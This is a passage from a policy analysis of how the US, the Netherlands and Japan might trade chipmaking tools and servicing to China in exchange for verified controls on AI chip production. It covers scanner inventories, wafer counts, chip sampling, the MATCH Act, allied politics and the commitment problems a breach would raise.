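Scanners are easier to track than chips. Huawei will probably make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, and each can move between data centres. China has only about 350 immersion scanners. A scanner needs a cleanroom and a very stable floor, and moving one takes weeks of dismantling and recalibration. Export licences can name the fab that will receive each scanner. ASML and Nikon know where they delivered the scanners they have already sold, which gives inspectors a list of sites that doesn't depend on China's honesty.

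The exporting governments make little use of this advantage today. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in verification and servicing rules after a sale let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools.

A count of scanners would have to be nearly perfect. In the middle case of the earlier chip output estimate, making 100,000 Ascend 950s a year would require only about 260 wafers a month, which would take 7 percent of one scanner's time. An inventory that found 99 percent of China's scanners would miss three or four machines. A secret line would also need etch, deposition and inspection tools, trained staff and a source of memory, so it would be much harder to hide than the scanner alone.

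### From the declared line to the finished chip

China would start by declaring its production lines. The list should include every line with an immersion scanner, even those that officially make 28nm chips, because McGuire suspects some of SMIC's 28nm sites of making more advanced chips. It should also include the plants that make high-bandwidth memory or package AI chips. For each line, China would give the process, the monthly capacity and the serial numbers of the main tools.

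Inspectors would then compare the list with the suppliers' delivery records and visit the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have them confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims, builds the agreed features into its chips, and makes nothing unauthorised. They could use cameras and employee interviews as well as their own observations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds permanent monitoring at the gates and searches for undeclared machines. The gate monitors would look for construction materials as well as chips and tools, since building work is an early sign of expansion.

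The next step is to count wafers. Fabs already mark each wafer with a code and track it through the line, but inspectors would want counts that SMIC couldn't edit. They could place counters where wafers enter and leave the line and protect the counters with tamper-evident seals like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends following this precedent for AI hardware. Inspectors could also compare the count with the fab's purchases of blank wafers and photoresist. Photoresist is a particularly good check for now because Chinese suppliers make very little of the kind immersion scanners use.

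Inspectors would then check the number of finished chips against the number of wafers. In the middle case, 1,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies should yield about 33,000 accelerators. If the packaging plant delivers only 25,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the shortfall of about 8,000.

The easiest way to cheat at this stage is to understate the yield. If SMIC reported that 57 percent of its dies worked when the true figure was 74 percent, it could divert enough good dies for almost 10,000 extra accelerators from every 1,000 wafers. Over a year's production of 1.07 million chips, it could divert enough for more than 300,000. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the rejected dies too, retesting some and watching the fab destroy the rest. Scher and colleagues apply the same principle to finished chips, counting a broken one as working until someone certifies its destruction.

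Counting memory gives a partial second check on the number of accelerators, since each model needs a fixed amount. But a count limited to high-bandwidth memory would miss the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory.

### Sampling the chips

Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of devices, for example one in every 1,000, to check that the chips' governance features work, since counting chips can't establish this. Testers would feed each device unexpected inputs, try to break into it to see whether it disables itself, and image its circuits to compare them with the approved design.

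Suppose that each chip has a probability p of entering the sample and that n chips have a hidden flaw. The probability that at least one flawed chip enters the sample is:

detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the chips is flawed and inspectors sample n chips at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one flawed chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie's footnote mislabels this as the chance of sampling none of the flawed chips, but their numerical example is correct. If 1 in 1,000 chips is flawed and inspectors sample 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of including a flawed one. If only 1 in 10,000 is flawed, the same sample size gives them about a 10 percent chance.

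| Flawed chips | Sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling 1 in 100 | Sampling 3 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3% | 24% | 56% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The first row shows how hard it is to find small batches. By Epoch AI's figures, 27 average Ascends have about as much computing power as 16 Nvidia H100s. The MIRI draft would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than that.

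Repeated cheating is easier to detect. If China slipped 100 flawed chips into production every month, the chance of sampling at least one within a year would be 70 percent. But the formula assumes testers always recognise a flawed chip. If they missed half of the flaws, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall from 63 to 39 percent.

Sampling one in 1,000 of the 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 1,070 chips a year, and sampling three in 100 would take about 32,000. Detailed imaging destroys the chip, and Aarne and Petrie would save the most expensive tests for part of the sample. A cheaper test, such as asking for a signed attestation, could cover every chip at the packaging plant. It would catch any chip that lacked the feature altogether, so the sample would be needed only to find subtler flaws.

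Aarne and Petrie would also send chips to testing sites at random and give each customer a random selection. A Chinese agency that had arranged for a flawed batch would then struggle to obtain it. Neither measure helps if the flawed chips leave the fab before the sampling starts, so sampling depends on the wafer counts to detect missing chips.

### Using the tools' own records

A scanner records the wafers it exposes, and the total should match the declared production. If each wafer needs 35 exposures, a declared output of 4,000 wafers a month requires 140,000 exposures. If the scanners recorded 175,000, the extra 35,000 would be enough for another 1,000 wafers.

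Some of the difference would be innocent, because fabs strip and re-expose wafers when a pattern comes out badly, and they also run test wafers. If inspectors had to accept an unexplained 3 percent, the operator of a line processing 4,000 wafers a month could hide 120 of them each month, enough for about 47,000 accelerators a year. Tool records would therefore limit large-scale cheating but could not rule out cheating.

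Full logs would also expose a fab's manufacturing recipes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* lists production-line instruments among its checks but warns that inspecting the machines would be difficult and disruptive, and would raise stronger concerns about secrets. It would be better to request a sealed counter that reports only the number of exposures. ASML could design one, but SMIC might suspect that the counter collected more data, so both sides would need to examine the design.

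The exporting governments could go further and control what a machine makes. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the equipment in the fab that makes the security processors so that it can produce only the approved design unless an international representative authorises a change. This might suit a small dedicated line, but SMIC would be unlikely to accept it on a line that serves many customers.

### How two published plans would monitor fabs

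Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor AI chips from the production of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are in a declared data centre. Any plant they can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also cap yearly production. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that is not yet written.

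Members of the agreement could normally sell each other AI chips, but every sale of chipmaking tools would need the council's unanimous approval. The council would first consider whether the buyer might divert the tools or leave the agreement. The draft would usually deny tools to non-members, so joining would make China eligible to buy them, but Washington could veto every sale. The draft would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with selling SMIC a scanner that would help it reach 5nm.

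The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 by following "Plan A". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario's text, describes how the plan would control new chips. The United States and China would order their chip designers and fabs to supply only licensed customers. Each country would also send auditors to the other's fabs to confirm that new chips went to data centres both countries could inspect.

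Astral Codex Ten calls control of the chip supply easy because so few companies design AI chips and so few fabs make them. That is true of known fabs, but the argument is weaker for a hidden production line, since a small fraction of one scanner's time could supply a large data centre. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

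In Astral Codex Ten's account, China agrees without being offered tools, because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Both plans also put American chips under inspection. The exchange would subject only Chinese production to inspection, so the tools would have to make up for the lack of reciprocity. If the request were as broad as either plan's, China would probably want more tools than the exporters are willing to supply.

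### What the checks could miss

An undeclared production line is the most serious gap. Inspectors can confirm that a known fab follows the rules, but they can't visit every building in China to prove that no other fab exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, treats proving such negatives as a basic difficulty in verifying AI agreements. Aarne and Petrie would rely partly on intelligence agencies, which could look for unexplained construction and watch the people and companies likely to run a secret project.

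Supplier records make this problem smaller for now, because almost every scanner capable of 7nm work came from abroad. The records will become less useful as Aishengna makes more machines, since each one that takes over 28nm work could free an ASML scanner for a secret line. The agreement should require China to declare the new scanners it makes, and inspectors should count them at Aishengna's factory. That concession will be easier to win while the company makes five machines a year than when it makes 50.

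China also has a large stock of AI chips that a registry of new production would miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and equals nine months of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, then refitting some of them with governance features. Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to count, because owners who declared them would be admitting to a purchase that broke American law and might expose their suppliers. Washington would probably have to promise not to use the census for prosecutions or sanctions.

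If the census missed 1.5 percent of the chips China had at the end of 2025, it would miss the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s. For the chips it found, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring equipment, made mostly from off-the-shelf parts, that data centres could add to existing hardware. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure the equipment stayed correctly connected. China is unlikely to agree to all this in exchange for tools, so the exporters should treat the existing stock as a known limit on what the deal can achieve.

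The same production line can make phone processors one week and AI chips the next by changing its masks. Huawei's phones may use about 8,000 wafers a month, and moving a tenth of those to Ascend 950s would yield more than 300,000 extra accelerators a year. Inspectors would have to monitor the whole line, including wafers that the fab says are for phones.

They can tell most of these wafers apart without studying the circuits. An Ascend 950 die is nearly three times the size of a phone processor, so they can identify the chip from the grid of dies on the wafer. Scher and colleagues would also look for high-bandwidth memory and for the specialised circuits that multiply matrices. Huawei could get around a simple size rule by joining more and smaller dies, so the governments would have to revise the rule with each generation of chips. Defining an AI chip by its performance is imperfect but workable.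 Aarne and Petrie point out that after the United States tightened its definition in October 2023, buyers largely stopped finding legal ways around it and turned to smuggling.

SMIC will claim that almost everything an inspector wants to see is secret, and much of it is. Yields, process recipes and customer orders have commercial value, and some customers may be military. Beijing would also worry that Washington could use the inspectors' findings to choose its next sanctions. For instance, a report that SMIC South was short of a certain inspection tool would show Washington which tool to withhold.

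Inspectors could reduce this problem by collecting less. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, monitors at a former missile plant could weigh vehicles leaving the site and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the plant. Inspectors at a fab's gate could similarly count sealed wafer carriers without learning the manufacturing process. An international team could keep the detailed records in China and send the governments only totals and unexplained discrepancies. The exporters would also have to agree not to use those records to enforce export controls. The monitoring rules could be public, since SMIC would know them anyway and outside experts could then look for weaknesses.

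### Matching the request to the offer

If exporters ask for too much in return for the tools, Beijing will refuse, or accept and look for ways around the terms. Asking for too little gives China years of extra production in exchange for little more than a spreadsheet of data. The pairings of offers and requests below are judgements about a reasonable opening position.

| Offer | Request |
|---|---|
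| Continued Dutch and Japanese servicing | A registry, declared production lines and occasional visits |
| American servicing and spare parts for advanced fabs | The same, plus continuous wafer counts and reconciliation with finished chips |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners or American inspection tools for excluded fabs | All of the above, plus attestation, location checks and chip sampling |
| NXT:2000i scanners or tools for memory stacks | All of the above, plus a cap on cluster size in Huawei's next chip design |

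The request grows with how much production the offer could add and how long the benefit would last. Tools for memory stacks belong in the last row because memory is the current bottleneck. Beijing may expect servicing to continue anyway, so a promise to continue it probably can't secure more than a registry.

Some of the requested features don't yet exist in a secure form. The exporters could accept a weaker version of attestation at first and require a stronger one in a named future chip. That chip could be Huawei's Ascend 970. Epoch AI expects it in late 2028, which might leave enough time for the design work. Aarne and Petrie similarly expect any international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology.

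Any offer that includes new machines should require wafer counts at every advanced fab. Without them, attestation would cover only the chips that Beijing chose to show.

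## Getting the Netherlands, Japan and the US Congress to agree

China would be negotiating with several governments at once, because each controls a different part of the offer. The US government can license American tools and repairs by itself, but the Dutch government must approve exports of ASML's scanners. Japan could undercut any limit on those scanners by letting Nikon sell more of its own. Congress is also considering a bill that would take much of the decision away from the president.

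### Who can permit or stop each item

| Item | Licence needed in December 2026 | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's immersion scanners, with their special parts and software | Dutch | Washington, by withholding American components |
| On-site repair by ASML's engineers | Mostly none | The Hague, with a new rule, or Washington, under the MATCH Act |
| Nikon's immersion scanners and Canon's simpler lithography machines | Japanese, for listed models | Washington, as with ASML |
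| Tokyo Electron's etch, deposition and coating tools | Japanese, for listed models | Washington, as with ASML |
| Tools, parts and repair from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | American, where Washington restricts the tool or the fab | No other government |
| Replacement lasers for scanners | American for Cymer at restricted fabs; Japanese for listed Gigaphoton products | Either government can stop only its own supplier |

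European Union law leaves export licences to national governments, so the European Commission has no vote on an ASML licence, although it represents the EU in trade disputes with Washington. The EU keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and a member state can add its own items for public security reasons. The Dutch used this power in 2023 to require licences for exporting immersion scanners. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry decides on export licences. It added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023 without naming China.

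American tools and servicing are the easiest items to offer because only the United States has to agree. China values lithography scanners and their maintenance more, but offering those requires the agreement of at least the Netherlands.

### How American rules reach foreign machines

American export law follows the product wherever it goes. A machine built abroad can fall under it because of the American parts inside, or because someone used American technology to make it. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers the second case. For chipmaking tools, it applies when a machine meets four conditions:

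1. It is a type of tool on the American control list.
2. It has a link to American technology. The maker may have used American technology or software directly, or the machine may contain chips from a fab that runs on American equipment.
3. It is going to China or, for a longer list of tools, to certain named Chinese fabs.
4. It is leaving a country that Washington has not exempted.

Almost any machine with electronics inside meets the second condition, because almost every fab in the world makes its chips with equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would make the condition even easier to meet by covering foreign machines whose chips were "presumptively" made with technology under American control, and those with any American content.

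The fourth condition protects ASML and Tokyo Electron because the Netherlands and Japan are among the 33 exempt countries. The exemption exists for diplomatic reasons. According to ChinaTalk, Washington tightened its own rules first and gave the two governments time to follow. Both have tacitly accepted the rule when Washington uses it to stop smugglers from moving banned tools through other countries, but they object to its use against sales they have chosen to allow.

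If the US ended the exemption and ASML kept selling, the US could fine the company, seize its American assets or cut it off from American technology. The US could also avoid confronting ASML directly by ordering Cymer, which makes lasers in California, not to supply them for scanners bound for China. ASML might then buy lasers from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, so even this method would work better with the Japanese government's help.

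### What the MATCH Act says

The latest texts of the two versions of the MATCH Act differ in substance, especially on servicing. ChinaTalk, however, describes them as identical in substance, with the Senate version only putting more weight on "positive incentives" for allies.

The House bill was at first closer to the Senate's. A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), asked allies to refuse all licences for servicing at covered fabs. On 20 April the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, presumably in this form. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026) had cited a Reuters report that the sponsors were softening the bill but keeping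 a nationwide restriction on ASML's immersion scanners.

| | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Tools that China cannot match in quality and volume, including all immersion scanners and through-silicon via, cryogenic etch and cobalt deposition tools | The same basic test, plus entries on the American control list that take in immersion scanners |
| Fabs covered | Chinese-owned advanced fabs; all sites of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and of their affiliates and many partners; Chinese toolmakers | Advanced fabs in China; sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if the company was already under American restrictions; Chinese toolmakers |
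| Exports of covered tools | Policy of denying licences | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both texts exclude fabs in China that foreign companies already own. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool counts as a match for a foreign one only if Chinese makers can meet 75 percent of demand from the restricted countries and chipmakers elsewhere are at least as willing to buy it as the market leader's tool. Chinese immersion scanners are far from meeting that test.

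The Senate text would end most outside support for China's scanners by requiring officials to refuse licences to service covered tools anywhere in the country. ASML could not repair an immersion scanner even at an ordinary 28nm fab. Under the House substitute, ASML would need a licence, which officials could grant. However, officials would have to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which most naturally means the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. An administration that wanted to permit repairs could instead rely on the clauses that create the licence requirement, which don't mention such a presumption.

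The House substitute is stricter than the Senate bill on allies that don't comply. It would require the Commerce Department to apply American controls to any ally that had not matched them by the deadline. The Senate bill would first require officials to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. Under both bills, the deadline could be extended only if the defence and energy secretaries agreed and there was evidence that the ally was taking concrete steps to match the controls.

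If either version became law on 31 December 2026, the Dutch and Japanese would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate text or 28 August under the House text. Extensions could move those deadlines to 28 August and 27 October, respectively. At the 2024 rate, China could buy almost 60 more immersion scanners in 240 days, which is why both texts include a provision for officials to report on how they are preventing stockpiling.

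### Where the bill stands

The act's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) says that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October.

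Reports from December conflict on whether the annual defense bill will include the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export control bills. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks saying that legislation from Senator Pete Ricketts, the MATCH Act's Senate sponsor, was already "baked into" the defense bill. But on 8 December IO+ reported Senator Gallego's warning that the MATCH Act might be left out and taken up next year. The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is also dated 8 December, and Congress aims to finish before the end of the year.

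A delay would help the Dutch, but perhaps not for long. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its backers include the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, so the Republicans' loss of their majorities need not stop it. Gallego, also a Democrat, wants the bill amended but expects enough support to keep restricting China's access to chip technology. The public also seems to favour restrictions. In a survey cited by IANS, 57 percent of Americans favoured strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them, though the question did not cover chipmaking tools.

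Concern about memory prices could persuade Congress to narrow the bill. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt loss of ASML's machines or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC and raise prices for American electronics makers and cloud companies. That is a reason to spare memory fabs in particular, but doing so would make it harder to limit AI chips, because memory is what Huawei lacks most.

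### What the act would do to an offer

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says the act takes discretion over these exports away from the Commerce Department. Supporters see this as a merit because an administration that wants a trade deal can't offer what it has no power to give. ChinaTalk points out that Beijing would also have less reason to punish a president whom Congress had left no choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it is "very useful" in talks with China to be able to refer matters to Congress. FDD Action (2026), which is campaigning for the bill, also argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

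The bill would be a serious obstacle to the exchange, though how serious depends on the version. The Senate version would make it policy to refuse licenses, with no expiry date. Its only waiver delays the deadline for allies, so an administration would need a new law to license a 2000i scanner in return for governance features.

The House substitute leaves more room for the exchange. An administration could argue that a verified agreement on AI chips justified overriding the presumption of denial, and the whole act would lapse after five years. Servicing would be even easier to bargain with. Beijing currently doubts that the Dutch would ever stop ASML's repairs, so a promise to continue them gives it little reason to make concessions. If each repair contract at SMIC needed a licence that officials could grant or refuse, Beijing would have a reason to make concessions in return for continued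 servicing. Of all the outcomes in Congress, this would probably suit the exchange best.

Both texts also contain a provision that could undo a deal that depends on allies. Suppose the Dutch government adopted its own controls and the United States then lifted American controls on Dutch exports. If the Dutch later licensed scanners for SMIC under the exchange, American officials might have to conclude that the Netherlands had "materially weakened" its controls, and they would then have 60 days under the act to restore the American ones. An administration that supported the exchange could decline to reach that conclusion, but the next administration could reach it about the same licences, and the Chinese government would know that from the start.

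Congress could solve these problems with an exception. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act to the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow responded by rejecting its trade agreement with Washington in January 1975, and Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, which the amendment was meant to help, fell. ChinaTalk understates this reaction when it says that there was little backlash because the measure came from Congress and not from the president.

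But Jackson-Vanik, unlike the MATCH Act, let the president waive its restriction for a country if doing so would promote freer emigration, and presidents did this for China every year from 1980 until 2001. A similar clause in the MATCH Act could allow licences for named tools as long as the president certified each year that China was building the agreed features into its chips and admitting inspectors. Congress could keep the power to vote the certification down. American negotiators would then have a legal restriction to bargain with and a lawful way to offer relief from it.

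Members of Congress who support the act because they distrust presidential deals would dislike any waiver, with some reason. Presidents renewed the Jackson-Vanik waiver for China for two decades, including after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. A waiver for chipmaking tools would need a stricter test, such as requiring inspectors to have reconciled the number of wafers with the number of finished chips.

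### What the allies have said, and what they could lose

The Dutch government has fought the act since the spring. In June, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported Dutch ministers' second visit to Washington in a short time. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains whose members include Japan. The Dutch government hoped that joining would convince Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

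It didn't, and the Dutch government's language has since hardened. The government formally rejected the act in November. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with good reason to publicise the quarrel, reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely unwise" on 2 December. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington again on 9 and 10 December. He told DutchNews, Darroch's outlet, that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect".

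The European Commission objects to how the controls are decided. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November. This objection does not rule out controls that the Dutch help to write.

Japan lets Tokyo Electron keep supplying and servicing advanced Chinese fabs, which is the clearest sign of its position. IO+ expects the act to affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Japanese toolmakers' sales to China are already falling, so the Japanese government has a reason to welcome new licences and to resist giving up the remaining sales.

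IO+ estimates that ASML could lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing in China, or up to $9 billion counting all its sales there. Darroch reports that JP Morgan recently cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expects Chinese demand for the less advanced machines to disappear if the act takes effect. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the House bill, says the Dutch will lose this market anyway, because Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that drives ASML out.

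ASML might also face penalties in China. In April China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws whose reach it considers unlawful. IO+ reports that Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then break Chinese law by obeying Washington. Beijing might also further limit exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

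### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Washington has tried to impose controls on its European allies before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe, partly in response to events in Poland. It ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on the pipeline and hardly consulted the governments concerned. Those governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later.

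ChinaTalk gives several reasons why the MATCH Act might fare better. Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and both already accept the Foreign Direct Product Rule in some cases. European governments also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas ASML's sales to China matter mainly to ASML and its suppliers.

The first reason is the strongest, because the act would also give allies months to respond. The last reason understates the Dutch objection, which is partly about who decides Dutch security policy. ASML's dependence on American lasers does not guarantee Dutch cooperation either. European turbine makers relied on American designs in 1982, and their governments still told them to fulfil their contracts.

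European companies had already signed contracts when Washington changed its mind, so their governments were defending existing business. The Dutch would be in the same position if Washington waited until China had broken the agreement to ask The Hague for new restrictions, because ASML would by then have machines on order and engineers on site.

### Why tightening is harder than loosening

The Dutch and Japanese governments would probably agree quickly to let their companies sell China more tools, but hesitate to stop the sales later. Loosening controls would bring the companies new orders at once. Tightening them again would take away business the companies had come to expect, and might expose them to Chinese penalties. Most of the cost of stopping ASML's sales would also fall on the Netherlands, while every country that fears unmonitored Chinese AI chips would share the security benefit.

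An unwritten promise can lapse easily. After the 2024 American election, the Dutch reportedly backed away from the handshake agreement to limit maintenance, and ministers did not have to repeal a law or explain a broken treaty to parliament.

The Dutch government has restricted exports even when doing so cost ASML substantial revenue. It blocked EUV sales to China in 2019, restricted newer immersion scanners in 2023 and later withdrew part of a licence it had already granted. But these decisions all concerned machines that had not yet left the Netherlands. Cutting off support for machines already in use would be harder, and the government has avoided doing so.

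Washington has the same weakness, as its deals over Nvidia's H20 and H200 showed. Critics of the Dutch government cite the H200 deal as proof that American companies get exceptions while Washington asks ASML to make sacrifices. If Beijing offered a large enough purchase of American goods, a future president might overlook a failed inspection.

Having several suppliers makes the problem worse, because the penalty works only if all of them stop supplying. If the Netherlands and Japan each had an 80 percent chance of acting in time, and decided independently, both would act 64 percent of the time. If the penalty also required the United States to act, with the same 80 percent chance, all three would act only 51 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real governments would influence one another's decisions. A prompt Dutch decision would make it easier for Japan to act, while a Dutch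 refusal would give Japan an excuse not to.

### What The Hague and Tokyo would have to promise

Washington should secure the promises to tighten export controls before the first new licence is issued. Until then, ASML and Tokyo Electron need the agreement to get the sales they want, whereas once deliveries begin, Washington would be asking them to give up sales they already have.

The Dutch and Japanese governments would first need the legal power to stop everything they promised to stop. They mainly lack power over repair work, so they should require licences for servicing at the named fabs and grant those licences while China complies. This would bring their servicing rules close to those in the House substitute. The Hague could therefore offer the change to Congress in return for an exemption from American jurisdiction, and could truthfully describe it as its own decision.

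The three governments would also need to put in writing a snapback, a provision for stopping exports again, with a deadline for acting after inspectors report a serious breach. The Dutch parliament and the Japanese government should approve the text in advance, so that a change of ministers or an American election doesn't end it. Exports should then stop without a new vote unless a government that wants to continue them persuades the others.

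Each government should promise to keep its companies from taking over sales to China that another country has suspended. If ASML suspended deliveries, Japan would have to keep Nikon from taking the orders. The same promise should cover lasers from Cymer and Gigaphoton, and etch tools from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

Sharing the cost would make the promises more believable. If the three governments agreed to cover half of ASML's lost servicing revenue for a year, they would pay between $500 million and $750 million, which three large economies can afford. Insuring all of ASML's Chinese sales would cost far more, so the agreement should keep the number of new machines small.

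ASML's contracts should allow it to suspend work when a licence ends, and China should agree not to apply its rules on foreign sanctions to such a suspension. Otherwise, ASML would face Chinese penalties for carrying out an agreement that China had signed.

In return, Washington would have to promise not to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule against sales and repairs that the agreement allows. A presidential promise might satisfy the Dutch government for a few years, but if the MATCH Act passes, only an exception in the law would be reliable.

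The Dutch might still refuse. Sjoerdsma says that Dutch companies decide for themselves where they export, which is hard to reconcile with a standing promise to pull ASML's engineers out of China if China breaches the deal. Without that promise, the exporters should not send new scanners. Washington could offer American inspection tools and repairs by itself, but it would have to ask for less in return. Even after a breach, Chinese fabs could keep running their scanners with ASML's help.

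## What China would keep if it broke the agreement

If inspectors reported a serious breach and all three exporting governments stopped supply within a week, China would still have the machines already delivered and everything its engineers had learned from using them. The more an offer consists of such lasting gains, the less China would lose by breaking the agreement.

### Why a scanner changes the next negotiation

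Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models it as a game between two states that share a stretch of territory. In each period one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Territory helps a state win wars, so a state that gives some up today will have worse odds if it fights tomorrow. When it receives a demand, it compares two values:

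fight now = chance of winning at today's odds / (1 − δ) − cost of war

concede = value of the land it keeps this period + δ × value of fighting next period at worse odds

The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. Dividing a benefit that arrives every period by 1 − δ gives its total value.

If small concessions shift the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight, because both prefer that one of them concede a little at a time. Bargaining can fail when a small concession would make the other side much stronger. In one of Fearon's examples, a river protects each state's capital, and a state that loses its own bank can be conquered quickly. Both states would be better off if the stronger one took a little land and then demanded nothing more. But it can't commit to stopping there, so the weaker one may prefer to fight at once.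 Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars.

Each side's bargaining power in this exchange depends on how well it would do if the deal collapsed, much as it would depend on the military odds if the threat were war. A repair visit improves China's position only until the next fault, but a new scanner improves it for years, so at the next negotiation Beijing could ask for more in return for keeping the governance features.

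The size of each concession matters too. Ten more NXT:1980i scanners would enlarge China's fleet by about 3 percent, which is a small concession in Fearon's sense. An EUV scanner would be a large one, because it would open the way to 5nm chips at scale. A first batch of NXT:2000i scanners would fall between the two.

The exporting governments face a harder problem than the states in Fearon's model, which know their odds of winning. The governments don't know how long Chinese fabs could run without their help, so they might give away more than they realise.

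### What would survive a breach

| What China would keep | How long it would last | What would reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners and other machines | Many years with support; perhaps one year to several without it | Worn lasers, missing parts and drifting alignment |
| Process knowledge | Indefinitely, but less useful with each new process | Moving to a process that needs different steps |
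| Trained engineers | The rest of their careers | Losing official software, diagnostics and training |
| AI chips already made | Several years | Faster chips elsewhere, and any governance features that still work |
| Designs learned by dismantling tools | Indefinitely | A lack of suppliers able to make the parts |

China would keep the process knowledge its chipmakers gained from using the tools, which is easy to overlook because it is not among the goods delivered. If SMIC used a KLA inspection tool to find which etch step was ruining its chips, it would correct the step and keep the extra yield even after the tool stopped working.

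If China broke the agreement, how it could use its existing AI chips would depend on their features. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that only verify how chips are used from agreements in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. A government that left the first kind of agreement could immediately use all its chips for forbidden work. Under the second kind, the chips would stay restricted until someone defeated their protection. Doing so might be slow if engineers had to open each chip, but a software flaw could let them unlock a large number at once.

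### How long a scanner runs without ASML

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. Faults between those visits need quick repairs. ASML's *Customer Support* page says the company fills more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours, partly by storing them near its customers. A Chinese fab that had to find a sensor on the grey market might wait weeks with the machine idle. Output would plausibly drop soon after ASML left, but these facts don't establish that every scanner would fail within a year, as some of ChinaTalk's experts predict.

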